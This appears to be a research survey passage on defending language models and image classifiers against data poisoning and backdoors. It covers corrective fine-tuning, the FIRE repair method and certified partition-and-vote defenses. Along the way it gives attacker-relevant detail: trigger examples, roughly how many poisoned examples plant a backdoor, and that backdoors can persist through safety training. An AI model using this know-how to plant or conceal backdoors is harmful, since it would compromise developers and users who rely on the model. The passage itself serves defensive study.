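Further training may weaken the effect of poisoned examples even if nobody finds them. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer in German whenever it saw the trigger, using 90 or 180 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000. They then trained it on corrective examples, which were German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these sharply weakened the backdoor, and at least 100 reduced its success rate to below 30%, but not to zero. In the Pythia model, 2,000 corrective examples reduced the rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow ordinary instructions.

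General clean data can also remove a backdoor but seem to be much less efficient than corrective examples, since nearly eliminating the Llama backdoor took about 100,000 harmless instructions. A developer with 1,000 examples doesn't have 100,000 more, but might well be able to write 100 corrective ones.

It is hard to know what to correct. Souly and colleagues' examples omitted the trigger but targeted the planted behavior by training the model to answer in English even when a question was in German. A defender worried about harmful requests can similarly guess the planted behavior and add examples of refusals. But if the model has been poisoned to praise one supplier's pumps whenever a certain phrase appears, the defender has no reason to write examples about pumps.

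The greatest weakness of a small fine-tuning set is that poison in it can persist, because fine-tuning is often the last stage before people use the model. Poison in pretraining data has to survive all the later training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, clean fine-tuning cut the planted shift in one model's preferences from 20.7 percentage points to 0.9. When a company fine-tunes on 1,000 examples and releases the result, no later training weakens any poison in those examples.

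These results may not hold for the largest models. Souly and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in larger models, and that the backdoors survived safety training, especially when the models could reason privately before answering.

### A repair that needs about ten clean images

Some defenses correct a model's answers during use without changing the model. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) describes one for image classifiers. Each layer of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, and in at least one layer a trigger tends to shift those numbers in roughly the same direction for every image. The method estimates this direction by comparing suspicious images with clean ones and with blurred or recolored copies of the suspicious images. It then subtracts the shift before the network finishes its calculation.

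The estimate improves as more suspicious images arrive. When the trigger was a small patch, a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly identified 5% of triggered images without the defense. With the defense, accuracy was 23% for the first suspicious image and 86% by the tenth, compared with 92% for ordinary images. The standard version of the defense uses 100 clean images for comparison, but for most attacks the results leveled off at about ten clean images.

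This makes the method attractive to someone with almost no trusted data, but a separate detector must first flag the suspicious inputs. When a fifth of the flagged images were clean, accuracy at the tenth image fell by about four points on average. The backdoor also stays in the model, so any triggered image the detector misses still activates it. Ahlers and colleagues trained the classifiers on full-sized datasets with 10% poison, so only the reference images were scarce. They have not tried the method on text.

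### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A developer can also train in a way that limits the effect of any one poisoned example. Deep Partition Aggregation, a defense that Wang and colleagues analyze, uses a fixed rule to split the training data into many parts based on each example's content. The developer trains a separate model on each part and uses the answer that most models give.

Adding a poisoned example changes only one part of the training data, so it can change at most one model's vote. If 70 of 100 models vote "stop sign" and 30 vote "speed limit", an attacker who switches 19 votes still leaves "stop sign" ahead by 51 to 49. No set of 19 additional examples can therefore change this answer, even if nobody detects them. The guarantee does not require the original data to be clean, but it protects only the answer those data produce, which may be wrong.

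More parts mean more votes, but each part must still be large enough to learn from. If a model needs 500 examples, the guarantee shrinks with the dataset:

| Training examples | Parts of 500 | Poisoned examples withstood if all models agree | If 80% agree and the rest give one other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100 | 49 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 9 | 5 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

With 1,000 examples there are only two parts, and an attacker who changes one vote produces a tie, so there is no guarantee. Cutting the data into smaller parts doesn't solve this, because the models then make more mistakes and disagree more often, which narrows the majority. The Lethal Dose Conjecture has the same limit of about *N*/*n*.

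The way around the limit is to reduce the amount of data each model needs. Wang and colleagues doubled the guarantee on CIFAR-10 this way and more than tripled it on German traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, altered copies of the images halved the number of originals each model needed, so they could split the same dataset into about twice as many parts.

Knowledge built into a model helps in a similar way. Voting models performed about as well as defenses that classify an image by its nearest neighbors when Wang and colleagues gave them the same hand-designed image features. Before that, the nearest-neighbor defenses had seemed to withstand far more poison.

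A pretrained language model also starts with a lot of knowledge, so it may need few examples to adapt to a simple task. If 50 were enough, a dataset of 1,000 could be split into 20 parts, and a unanimous vote among models trained separately on each part would withstand nine poisoned examples. That is still fewer than the 30 or so that can plant a backdoor.

Voting is harder to apply to text, because a change in one token affects all the tokens that follow. Many changes are also harmless, such as starting an answer with "To" instead of "You". *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore calculates how many votes an attacker must change to produce one *particular* harmful output. Suppose 100 models vote on what an office assistant should do with an email, and 45 vote to archive it, 40 to forward it and 15 to delete it. Changing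 three votes from "archive" to "forward" is enough to make the assistant forward the email. An attacker who wants the email deleted must change 19 votes, because "delete" has to overtake both other actions.

In the backdoor tests, splitting the data and voting reduced the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that the system is slower to use, because every model has to run for every answer. Training only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee.

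The defense may work better in practice than its guarantee implies, because backdoors need a minimum number of examples. The guarantee is based on the assumption that a single poisoned example is enough to control a model's vote. If each of 20 models needs about 30, an attacker who plants 30 in total gets only one or two into each part. Controlling 11 of the 20 models would take about 330, even if the attacker could choose which part each example goes to, and 330 poisoned examples would be hard to miss in a set of around 1,000. However, developers often make many passes over very small datasets, which gives each poisoned example more influence, so an attacker could need far fewer.
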